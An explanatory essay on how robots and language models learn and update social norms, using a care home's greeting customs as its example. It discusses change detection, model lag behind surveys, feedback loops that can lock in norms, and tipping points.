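The first carer to call Mrs Clarke "Ada" breaks the rule about surnames. People may remember the carer for starting a change if her colleagues do the same over the next few months, but they will think she was over-familiar if nobody does. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, and neither the robot nor her colleagues can tell on the day which it will be.

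Coggins and Steinert give the example of office clothes. Steve Jobs and Mark Zuckerberg wore casual clothes to work when people still expected office staff to dress formally. Twenty years ago, people would probably have thought an ordinary office worker dressed like that had misunderstood the dress code or was ignoring it. Formal dress has since become much less common, and Coggins and Steinert think the two executives helped by showing others that they could dress casually too. They call such people "norm entrepreneurs", a term from earlier research on how norms change.

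Most violations do not start a trend, so Coggins and Steinert consider it safer to assume that an apparent violation is a real one. This is a sensible guess in any single case, but a robot that always makes it will be wrong at the start of every change in a norm.

Norms can also change fast. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people in Europe stopped shaking hands within weeks, after health bodies and governments advised against it. A robot that had learned from years of greetings would have kept offering its hand. But the change did not last everywhere, so a robot that had deleted the norm in 2020 would have needed it again in some places. In the same 2023 paper, Coggins and Steinert give the handshake as an example of a custom that people in English-speaking countries still cling to.

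A robot that updates its norms too slowly will follow and perhaps enforce a norm that people have dropped, which could also delay the change. If it updates too quickly, it will mistake a few violations for the end of a norm and start breaking a rule that people still care about.

### How fast to forget

Suppose the robot has recorded 1,000 greetings, 950 of them by surname. The staff then switch, and from that day only 5% of greetings use surnames. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the robot treats surnames as the norm whenever it estimates that more than half of greetings use them. If it counts every greeting equally, its estimate after n further greetings will be about

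(950 + 0.05n) / (1,000 + n),

which falls to 50% when n is 1,000. If the robot had started with 10,000 greetings in the same proportions, it would need another 10,000. The more experience it has, the longer it takes to notice that something has changed.

A common remedy is to give old observations less weight. If they lose half their weight every h greetings, the estimate after the switch will be about

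0.05 + 0.9 × 2^(−n/h),

which falls to 50% when n equals h. A robot with a half-life of 50 greetings therefore needs 50 greetings to notice the change, and one with a half-life of 5 needs only five.

A short half-life also makes the robot easier to mislead. The last column of the table shows how many first-name greetings in a row would push the estimate below 50% even if the old norm had not changed.

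| How the robot remembers | Greetings needed after a real change | Unusual greetings in a row that flip the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Counts everything equally | 1,000 | 901 |
| Half-life of 50 greetings | 50 | 47 |
| Half-life of 5 greetings | 5 | 5 |

If greetings were independent, only about one in 3.2 million sets of five greetings would all use first names under the old norm. But visitors often come in groups. When five members of a family arrive for a birthday and all say "Hello, Ada", the robot with the shortest memory infers that the staff have stopped using surnames.

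Norms that people follow less consistently cause trouble even without such groups. Suppose staff consistently use surnames in 70% of greetings. With a half-life of 5 greetings, the robot's estimate is about as reliable as a count of 14 greetings, and it will fall below 50% roughly one time in twenty even though the norm hasn't changed. With a half-life of 50, the estimate is as reliable as a count of 144 greetings and will almost never fall that low. The longer half-life is therefore better while the norm is stable, but not just after it changes. To choose the right half-life, the robot would need to know already whether the norm is changing, which is what the estimate is meant to detect.

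The norm-learning algorithm by Sarathy and colleagues involves the same choice. If the weight on new evidence, p₂, is 0.1, old evidence loses half its weight about every 6.6 answers. A half-life of 50 answers would require a p₂ of about 0.014. The "changing contexts" in the paper's title are a library and a boardroom, and the norms in each stay the same. However, the algorithm sets new weights for each answer, so a designer could make it discount old evidence faster when a change seems likely.

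The robot's intervals would not show that a norm was changing. After many answers, the interval for surnames would be very narrow, and it would move from near 1 to near 0 as people switched. Halfway through the change, it would look the same as the interval for a permanently divided community.

### Looking for the change itself

The robot could compare estimates from a short memory and a long one. After the family's visit, the short-memory estimate would be 48% and the long-memory estimate 89%. This gap would be a reason to investigate before changing the rule. Meanwhile, the robot could keep using surnames itself but stop correcting people who use first names, because correcting others requires more evidence.

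Statisticians have also developed tests for sudden changes. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) applies one of them, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), to networks of software agents. The test monitors measures such as inequality in the agents' rewards, and raises an alarm when they rise far enough above their usual level to suggest that a harmful norm is emerging.

A version for greetings could keep a running score, S, and update it after each greeting:

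S_new = max(0, S_old + x − 0.3).

Here x is 1 for a first name and 0 for a surname. The 0.3 is the usual 5% rate of first names plus a margin, so that the occasional first name has no lasting effect. Suppose the alarm goes off when S reaches 5. The family of five would raise the score to 3.5, and twelve surname greetings would bring it back to zero. After a real switch, the alarm would go off within about eight greetings. The test is therefore much faster than a half-life of 50, and the birthday party does not set off the alarm.

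The designer has to choose the margin and the threshold, and these settings would not suit a norm that people followed only 70% of the time. The system for software agents adjusts its own threshold, raising it when alarms exceed a target rate. That should reduce false alarms, but it would also make the system slower to react when many norms really were changing.

Even a correct alarm shows only that behaviour has changed. To find out whether people still demand the old behaviour, the robot needs other evidence, starting with who is departing from it. Fifty first-name greetings from one agency nurse are much weaker evidence of a change than one each from fifty members of staff. The staff's rule may never have applied to visitors. A departure by someone others copy could matter more than most, as with Jobs and Zuckerberg, so a first-name greeting from the home's manager might deserve extra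 weight.

The robot can also learn from objections, especially by comparing them over time. If colleagues corrected carers for using first names in January but let it pass in March, the demand for surnames has probably weakened, even if most staff still use surnames. If nearly all the staff have switched to first names but residents keep asking them not to, the residents still hold the norm and the staff are breaking it more often. Silence from residents who depend on a carer would again be weak evidence.

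A robot can learn of a change faster from what people say than from counting what they do. If the manager announces that staff will use first names from Monday, the robot does not need to wait for 50 greetings to detect the change. Similarly, nobody needed to count handshakes in 2020 to learn of the official advice. But an announcement only shows what the manager has decided, and the residents may disagree. If Mrs Clarke says, "Please call me Ada," the robot knows how to address her but learns little about how to address the man in the next room. For names, it may be best to ask each resident, in which case the robot does not need a rule for the whole home.

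Asking is also a way to find out which of several known norms applies. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) considers a newcomer that knows several possible sets of norms and must work out which is in force. It distinguishes between whether the newcomer will eventually recognise the right set however it behaves and whether it can do so by choosing its actions well. A robot that stored both "shake hands" and "do not shake hands" could switch between them without relearning either.

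Oren and Meneguzzi pointed out in 2020 that many systems assume a set of norms fixed at design time. Their own basic method would drop the rule about surnames after a single first-name greeting, while the version that counts evidence would be slow to drop it after a long period of compliance. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* mentions techniques that let agents adjust gradually to shifting norms instead of starting again. NormGym cannot test such techniques, because its norms stay fixed. This research mostly concerns software agents, and there is little evidence on how well a robot could detect that people were abandoning a custom.

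### Norms learned from old text

A robot that learns its norms from text can be out of date before it is deployed. In 2020 and 2021, Nahian and colleagues proposed training a model on examples of normal and improper behaviour, such as those in children's stories, and using it to steer what an artificial agent learns. Coggins and Steinert objected that stories only ten years old may contain outdated ideas about parenting.

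Today's language models learn from far more than stories, but their training text still includes decades of old writing. Training also stops on a particular date, and the model learns of later changes only if somebody retrains it or supplies newer material.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) examines an extreme case of a fixed training date, a model trained only on writing from the past. Its moral judgements leaned the same way as the oldest available polls on five of eight topics. This is weak evidence that the model had acquired the attitudes of its period, because random guessing would match the polls on at least five topics 36% of the time, and the polls were taken after that period.

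In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure whether models can keep up with moral change. They further trained two sizes of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, on texts from one century at a time, from the 13th to the 21st. This produced 18 models, which stood in for people of the past. In the PG-Follow test, another model learns from the preferences of each century in turn. At each step, the test compares its answers to moral questions with those of that century's model and scores their similarity, up to a maximum of 1.

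The simplest approach was to retrain the model on each new century's preferences. Another was to extend the trend and train the model on the predicted preferences. For example, if surname use had fallen from 95% to 85% to 75% over three months, this method might aim for 65% in the fourth.

Qiu and colleagues tested both approaches, following preferences and forecasting them, with two standard ways of training a model on preferences. Direct preference optimisation learns straight from people's choices between answers, and every version trained this way had a total PG-Follow score between 6.6 and 7.0, out of a maximum of 9. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a separate model to predict those choices, and scores with this method ranged from 0.6 to 6.8. The training method therefore made more difference than whether the model followed or forecast preferences. Qiu and colleagues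 call these results exploratory.

It is also doubtful how well the models represent past centuries. Llama 3 had learned from modern text before it saw any medieval writing, and Qiu and colleagues found that the historical models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent. Each step in the test lasts a century, so staff could stop using surnames and return to them several times within one step.

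A second test, PG-Predict, awards higher scores for matching the values of later centuries. A third, PG-Coevolve, does the same when the stand-ins for people also learn from the model. Qiu and colleagues say that they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but both tests count closeness to later values as progress. That takes the norm-to-ought step, because it assumes that later values are better. The assumption is plausible for the abolition of slavery, but a robot could not apply it to every new custom in a care home.

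### How far behind are current models?

More recent tests use surveys, which allow comparisons over years instead of centuries. They measure whether existing models know how attitudes have changed, whereas ProgressGym tests methods for keeping a model up to date.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) reports the most favourable result. It compares GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with three rounds of the World Values Survey, which has asked many of the same questions around the world since 1981. On 75 questions common to all three rounds, both models' answers were closest to the responses in the latest round. However, this comparison included only countries whose views the models already represented fairly well.

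Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested four models on 40 countries, using surveys from about 1999 to 2023. They placed each country on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. They then asked each model how people in the country would answer the survey questions, without mentioning a year. The first two columns of results cover the 36 countries whose values had clearly moved, and the last covers ten that had moved steadily in one direction.

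| Model | Countries where the latest survey was the closest match | Average lag behind the latest survey | Typical share of the real change reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | 7.0 years | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 42% | 6.0 years | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | about 57% | 4.7 years | 68% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | about 57% | 4.5 years | 56% |

These lags may overstate how old-fashioned the models are. Daryani and colleagues matched each answer to the nearest survey, so random errors could make a model look out of date but never ahead of the latest survey. When they averaged the distances over all 36 countries, every model fitted the latest survey best, which agrees with the finding by Liu and colleagues. But attitudes may have moved further since that survey, which would put the models further behind the present than the table suggests.

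The results on change are harder to explain away. Daryani and colleagues named the year of each survey in their questions, and the models still understated how far the ten countries had moved. In four countries where little had changed, every model showed more movement than the surveys did, though four countries are too few to establish a pattern. Six countries had reversed direction, which gave the four models 24 chances in total to reproduce a reversal. They produced a sharp turn at least half the real size in only four of those 24 cases. A method that only extended past trends would also miss reversals like these and the return of the handshake.

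*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) reached similar conclusions with more questions and six models, including GPT-5.4. The researchers collected 10,360 pairs of survey results, each pairing one country's answers to a question in an earlier year with its answers in a later year. For each model, they excluded the quarter of question and country combinations where the model's knowledge was weakest. Even so, when attitudes had changed noticeably, a model's predictions for the two years were both closer to the real answers from the same one of those years in 80 to 87% of pairs. When the question named no year, the newest survey was the closest match in only 46 to 48% of cases.

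Telling the models which year to consider improved 20 to 44% of predictions, depending on the model, but made a similar share worse. When attitudes to family and personal life had changed a lot, the models got the direction of change right 82 to 94% of the time, compared with about half the time for democracy and social inequality.

A robot that stored only the most common answer could miss a large change in attitudes, as one of the survey questions shows. In 1996, 70% of respondents in Bangladesh said that army rule was a very bad way to govern the country. By 2018 only 39% did, but "very bad" was still the most common answer. In 68% of the pairs where attitudes had shifted, the most common answer stayed the same. A robot that recorded only "residents want surnames" could likewise miss a fall in support from 95% to 55%.

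Both 2026 studies measure national attitudes, and Saha and colleagues note that their benchmark leaves out everyday customs. Neither study shows how far behind a model would be on forms of address, let alone on what the staff of one care home agreed last month. A robot could still start from a language model's estimate, but the designer would have to decide how much weight to give it. Suppose the model estimates that 95% of greetings use surnames, and the designer gives this as much weight as 1,000 observed greetings. In a home where staff use surnames only 5% of the time, a robot that counts every greeting equally would need to hear 1,000 greetings before its own estimate fell to 50%. The robot would need to hear only ten if the designer gave the model's estimate the weight of ten greetings.

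## How a learned norm can become locked in

Suppose all the staff have switched to first names, but the robot still says "Mrs Clarke" because it hasn't recorded enough greetings to change its rule. The robot is out of date, but the norm among the people has changed. Norm lock-in would occur if the staff kept using surnames partly because the robot did, and would otherwise have stopped. The manager could test whether the robot was keeping the norm in place by switching it off for a few months. If the staff still used surnames, the norm would have some other support, such as residents who like it.

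### Four premises

The argument that robots could lock in a norm has four premises:

1. Robots learn norms from how people behave.
2. People take the robots' behaviour as a sign of what is normal or expected.
3. People's changed behaviour goes back to the robots as data.
4. No independent source of information corrects the error.

If all four hold, the use of surnames could persist in the home. A new carer hears the robot say "Mrs Clarke" and does the same. The robot records her greeting as further evidence that staff use surnames, although she was only copying the robot. Nobody corrects it, so it keeps using surnames, and the next new carer hears them from both the robot and the first carer.

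The first premise is true of the learning methods described so far, but many robots will follow written rules instead. A robot with a fixed rule can also discourage people from dropping a norm, and its behaviour would be harder to change, since no number of first-name greetings would alter it. Learning adds a different danger, because the robot can become more confident in a norm based on evidence it helped to produce.

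### Whether people follow robots

Psychologists have studied conformity since the 1950s with a test devised by Solomon Asch. A participant says which of three lines matches another line in length, after several actors have given the same wrong answer. *The power of social influence* reports that Asch's 123 participants gave wrong answers in 36.8% of these trials, and that the average in 44 close replications was 25%.

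*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) reports a repeat of the test with robots in place of the actors. According to Gizmodo, 60 adults took it either alone, with three other people or with three small humanoid robots. The adults often went along with the people's wrong answers, but the robots did not sway them. The researchers then tested children aged 7 to 9 (43 of them, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Children Are Susceptible to Robot Peer Pressure, Study Suggests*), who did conform to the robots.

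*Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026) summarises other research showing a similar difference, in which children under ten tend to conform to robots, while adults have resisted in many studies, though not all. This is a serious objection to the second premise, because nearly everyone in a care home is an adult. The adults may have resisted because they had no relationship with the robots and did not regard them as authorities. Residents who see the same robot every day, and know that it reports to the staff, might react differently.

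Asch's test is also an imperfect guide because the participants could see the lines for themselves. Psychologists distinguish normative influence, where people go along with others to be accepted, from informational influence, where they treat others as a source of facts. A new carer may not seek the robot's approval but still assume it is right about how staff address residents. González-Oliveras and colleagues report that when researchers separated the two, normative influence was more common with people, but informational influence was similar for computers, robots and people.

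Their own experiment tested informational influence on 22 secondary school students. Each student worked through a geometry problem with a robot, and all of them produced evidence pointing to the right solution. The robot then proposed a wrong one and argued for it. Three students accepted the wrong solution at once, 11 accepted it after a debate, and eight never accepted it. With so few students, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 41% to 83%. The robot also gave arguments, unlike a robot that says "Mrs Clarke" in a corridor.

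People may not accurately report how far they follow robots. The experiment *Who will you imitate?* compared schoolchildren's questionnaire answers with video of them playing an imitation game with a robot called Nao. The children said they had copied the robot's odd movements more than the video showed, perhaps because they thought this was the right answer. A care home that relied on a questionnaire to measure its robot's influence could also overestimate it, or could underestimate it, since adults may be reluctant to admit copying a machine.

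None of these experiments tested whether people learn a community's norms from a robot. They make the second premise plausible for newcomers, who have little other evidence of the norms, and doubtful for someone who has lived in the home for five years. However, a robot can change what people do without changing what they believe, as when it leaves Ada's soup at the window.

### When people and robots repeat each other's beliefs

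The third premise matters most if the robot doesn't recognise its own influence in the data. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this mistake mathematically for AI systems such as chatbots.

In the model, one AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number, such as the percentage of residents in the care home who would mind being called by their first names. People keep making their own observations, which are noisy but accurate on average. They report their overall estimates, and how confident they are, to the system. The system combines the reports and tells everyone the result, which people then combine with their own observations.

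The system weights each person's reported confidence by λ₁, and each person weights the system's by λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own, and a weight of 0.1 means counting it a tenth as much.

Everyone, including the system, treats what they hear as independent evidence, so the same opinion can be counted more than once. Suppose a carer tells the system that she thinks most residents would mind. Later the system tells her that the staff think most residents would mind, and she becomes more confident, although the staff view includes her own. She reports her increased confidence to the system, which counts her opinion again.

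The effect of one round trip is easy to calculate. If the system becomes one unit more confident, each person's confidence rises by λ₂, and the system then adds λ₁ times that rise for each of N − 1 people. It therefore gets back

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

units of confidence without anybody having observed anything new. If this number is 0.5, the later echoes are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and never add up to more than one extra unit. If it is 1.1, each echo is larger than the last, and after 100 round trips the original unit has become nearly 14,000. New observations arrive at a steady rate, so they eventually make almost no difference.

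Qiu and colleagues proved that everyone's estimate converges on the truth if the number is at most 1, and that the probability of this is zero if the number is greater than 1. They also ran the model 15 times at each of three settings. The groups approached the true value at 0.9, but every group settled on a false one at 1.1.

The threshold can be low. With 101 agents (100 people and the system), 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 is 1, so lock-in follows if both weights are just above 0.1. In a home with 30 people and one system, both weights would have to exceed about 0.18.

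These figures depend on the weights staying the same as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each opinion less when it is one of many. The system might do so too. If it gave each of the 100 people a weight of 0.01, they would together count as much as one observer, and the number would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require a much stronger condition, that people trust the system more than themselves.

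The proof also doesn't establish how wrong the group will be. An estimate that settles at 31% when the truth is 30% counts as false convergence, just like one that settles at 80%. Because people's observations are accurate on average, nothing in the model favours an old norm over a new one, and what a group locks in depends on what its members happened to observe early on.

### Applying the model to norms

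The model concerns beliefs about something that has a true value. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a population may converge on harmful beliefs where there is no objective truth, but their theorem does not establish this. To apply the model to surnames, we would need to assume that some fact about the norm stays fixed while people's beliefs about it change. The number of residents who privately prefer surnames might be such a fact, but the number who demand that staff use them probably isn't, because people may start to demand what they think everyone else demands, which would make their mistaken belief true.

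We would also have to assume that people get their own evidence about what residents prefer and act on their combined beliefs. The model would then describe one way a home could reach pluralistic ignorance, with everyone confident that the others want surnames.

The true value never changes in the model, but real norms do change, and the same arithmetic suggests that this would make matters worse. Suppose the number is 1.1 and most residents really do prefer surnames for the first two years, then change their minds. By then, everyone's confidence has grown so much that a few hundred new observations barely move it. This goes beyond what Qiu and colleagues proved, but it is closer to what people usually imagine lock-in to be.

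### A simulation and a year of chatbot messages

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with written opinions instead of numbers. They gave 100 agents, each a copy of OpenAI's small language model GPT-4.1 Nano, opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert authority, although its only information was the agents' opinions. In each round, it summarised those opinions, and the agents consulted it and revised their views. The researchers then scored each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with opposite positions at the two ends.

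One topic was whether people would remember the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals by not retiring. The agents began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. On all four topics, the agents ended up around 0.1 or 0.9, and this held across eight runs.

The simulation assumed the second and fourth premises, because the agents were instructed how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the loop. If the authority had only averaged the agents' opinions, those opinions should have converged near the middle. Something else pushed them towards one end, perhaps the language model's own biases.

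The evidence from real users is more mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They arranged the concepts in people's messages in a tree, from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. Their main tests covered concepts about morality, politics or religion.

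The researchers expected diversity to fall over time. It did for people using GPT-4, but it rose for people using GPT-3.5 Turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell for users of both models.

They also expected the trend to turn downwards whenever a version trained on newer human data replaced an older one. On the main measure, it turned downwards at all three changes they could test. The results were mostly the same on other measures, but one moved the other way, though not significantly, at the last change to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then followed the most active 1% of users, allowing for differences between individuals. Diversity was lower after updates in all six analyses, but the difference was statistically significant in only two.

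Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. People may simply have learned what each version was good at. They suggest that the increases could have a similar cause, as users discovered more of what the models could do. Even if the feedback loop caused the drops, a narrower range of topics is very different from a locked-in norm, because two people who both ask about religion may hold opposite views on it.

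Language provides better evidence that AI systems change what people do. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review studies finding that writing styles have become less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers. They explain that language models favour the most probable wording, so people who use them pick up common phrases and then write the text that later models learn from. They also cite research in which people talking to voice assistants softened their accents or spoke in more socially desirable ways.

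It is less clear how often people let AI systems make decisions for them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, define delegation as adopting a system's recommendation in an important decision with little checking or thought. By this definition, a carer who asks a chatbot how to address residents has delegated the decision only if she follows its advice without considering alternatives. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno conclude that existing studies do not establish that delegation is widespread, since most measure intentions or reported use.

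They also argue that people's decisions will not inevitably become more alike, because different models, personal settings and distrust of algorithms could preserve variety. Several experiments have found that people who use the same model produce more similar work. But according to Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, nobody has studied what happens when that work is used to train the next model, which is the step the lock-in argument depends on.

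### What could correct the error

The fourth premise is probably the weakest in a small home. Ada can tell the robot to use her first name, and the manager can change its settings. New carers arrive from places with other customs, and an inspector may ask why everybody is so formal. Qiu and colleagues likewise list fact-checking among the forces that could pull people and AI systems away from lock-in, but leave open how strong these forces are.

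Corrections are less likely if one company's system learns from 500 homes at once. One resident's request would be a tiny part of the data, and each manager might assume the system reflected what happened everywhere else. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also point out that a supervisor with too little time or information may just approve whatever the machine recommends.

To try to remove the robot's influence from its data, the designer could delete the robot's own greetings from the log. But the new carer's "Mrs Clarke" would remain, and it looks like any other human greeting. Similarly, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that developers of language models can filter machine-written text out of the training data but can't recover how people would have behaved if they had never used a model.

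A more informative experiment would be to have the robot greet people on one corridor without using names for a month. If surnames became less common there than on the other corridors, the robot had probably been helping to keep them in use. The robot could also give less weight to greetings that came soon after its own, which would reduce λ₁ in Qiu and colleagues' model.

### Useless norms without punishment

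Oldenburg and Tan, whose apple-gathering agents learned false norms by watching experienced ones, also simulated three learners with no experienced agents to watch. These learners locked in norms that none of them had held at the start. Every 15 steps, each learner randomly picked some norms to follow, with a higher chance of picking those it believed in more strongly.

Shared norms appeared even though no agent punished any other. If one agent happened to try not moving while it faced east, the others saw it pass up chances to gather apples and became slightly more confident that a norm forbade moving while facing east. They were then more likely to try following the norm themselves, which gave the first agent evidence for it. In a typical run, all three agents had accepted several of the same norms by step 300.

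Many of these norms were useless. The ban on moving while facing east emerged in 6 of the 13 runs, and a ban on moving when the river was more than 55% dirty in 8. (The published table gives these as 0.46% and 0.61%, but the figures match fractions of 13 runs.) A useful norm requiring "egalitarian" agents to clean the river when it was more than 30% dirty also emerged in 8 runs.

Oldenburg and Tan think the useless norms lasted because the agents had a built-in penalty for breaking any norm they believed in. Agents that weighed whether a norm was worth following might have dropped more of them. They also cite research suggesting that pointless rules can help keep a whole system of norms stable. Still, people in a care home have reasons to question norms and ways to object to them, which these agents lacked.

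Norms can also disappear. In a related experiment, Oldenburg and Tan simulated six agents, two in each role, and replaced each agent at the end of its life with one that had not yet learned the norms. The simulation began with three experienced agents. A ban on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. But all three initial obligations, including the duty to clean the river, eventually disappeared, even when agents lived for 600 steps.

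One reason was that everybody followed the ban, so a newcomer had five agents to learn it from, whereas the obligations applied to particular roles, so it had only one other agent to watch. Oldenburg and Tan also suspect that the random choice of norms contributed. Agents picked a new set every 10 steps and often dropped an obligation before they had finished carrying it out, so others saw fewer completed examples.

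If something similar happened in a care home, a false rule against sitting by the door might outlast the staff's duty to speak directly to Edith. Everyone would appear to follow the seating rule at every meal, but only a few carers would ever have a chance to show a newcomer how to speak to Edith. But real carers can also explain a duty, so they need not forget it just because new staff seldom see it.

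### How many people it takes to change a norm

People often keep following a norm until they see others drop it. Robots that keep following it could therefore raise the number of people who have to drop it before others will. The following is an illustration, not a finding about real homes.

Suppose robots supply a share r of all the greetings that people hear and always use surnames. Most staff will switch to first names once these make up a share t of the greetings they hear. If early adopters supply a share h of the human greetings, first names make up h(1 − r) of the total. The others therefore switch when

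h = t/(1 − r).

If t is 25% and r is 30%, the early adopters must supply 36% of human greetings instead of 25%.

| Robots' share of greetings | Human share needed if t = 25% | Human share needed if t = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 30% | 36% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 80% | Impossible | Impossible |

In most rows of the table, the robots only make the change harder. In the last row, they lock in the old norm for anyone who is waiting, because first names could never make up more than 20% of what people hear. A single robot that greeted people as often as each of 40 staff would have little effect, raising the share needed from 25% to 25.6%.

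People may also discount what robots do, as the adults in Vollmer and colleagues' experiment seem to have done. If people gave a robot's greeting a fifth of the weight of a person's, robots that supplied 30% of greetings would raise the share of people needed to change the norm only to about 27%.

The 25% figure has some experimental support. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) had ten online groups agree on a name for a pictured face, paying people when their answers matched. The researchers then added participants who always used a different name. The groups switched to that name only when these participants made up about a quarter of the group or more.

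People in those groups had no reason to care which name the group adopted, as long as they matched their partners. Residents who think first names are disrespectful would probably be harder to persuade. The groups also included no one committed to keeping the old name, whereas the robots in the illustration are.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran a similar naming game with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. A committed minority could overturn a convention there too, but the size needed depended on the model and on which name the group had already adopted, so we should not treat 25% as a constant. The result also casts doubt on the assumption that robots would always show the old norm, since those running on language models might switch when enough others did.

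A learning robot might also switch when people do. Suppose robots supply 80% of greetings and change their rule once more than half of the greetings in their log use first names. If they count only human greetings, they will switch soon after half of those use first names, and people will mostly hear first names from then on. If they also count each other's greetings, first names can never exceed 20% of the log, so the robots will never switch, and neither will the people who are waiting for others to switch first.

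### Robots that speed up change

The same arithmetic applies when the robots adopt the new norm. Suppose the manager sets them to use first names from Monday. If the robots supply 10% of all greetings, early adopters need to supply only 17% of human greetings for first names to reach the 25% threshold. If the robots supply 30%, they pass the threshold on their own.

Robots may be particularly good at being the first to depart from a norm, because they don't worry about seeming over-familiar. A carer who would like to speak directly to Edith might hesitate if none of her colleagues do. If the robot already asks Edith whether she wants tea, the carer has an example to follow, and her colleagues may be less likely to take her behaviour as criticism.

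A robot can also create a norm that nobody planned. If the care-home robot fetches drinks but can't give out medicine, residents will learn to ask it for tea and call a nurse for painkillers. After a while, the nurses might expect residents to try the robot first and become impatient with someone who asks a nurse for tea, though that resident may have wanted somebody to talk to. The robot has then helped to replace an old norm with one that some residents like less.

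Changes in language show that new habits can spread beyond the people who use a technology. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite research that found words associated with language models becoming more common in podcasts, presumably without anyone deciding that podcasters should talk this way.

A company that supplies robots to 500 homes could change overnight how every robot greets residents. This would be a quick way to end a custom such as talking over people with dementia. But if the company misjudged what residents want, the mistake would spread just as quickly, and the robots would call Mr Hughes "Gareth" the next morning even though he has always asked staff to use his surname.
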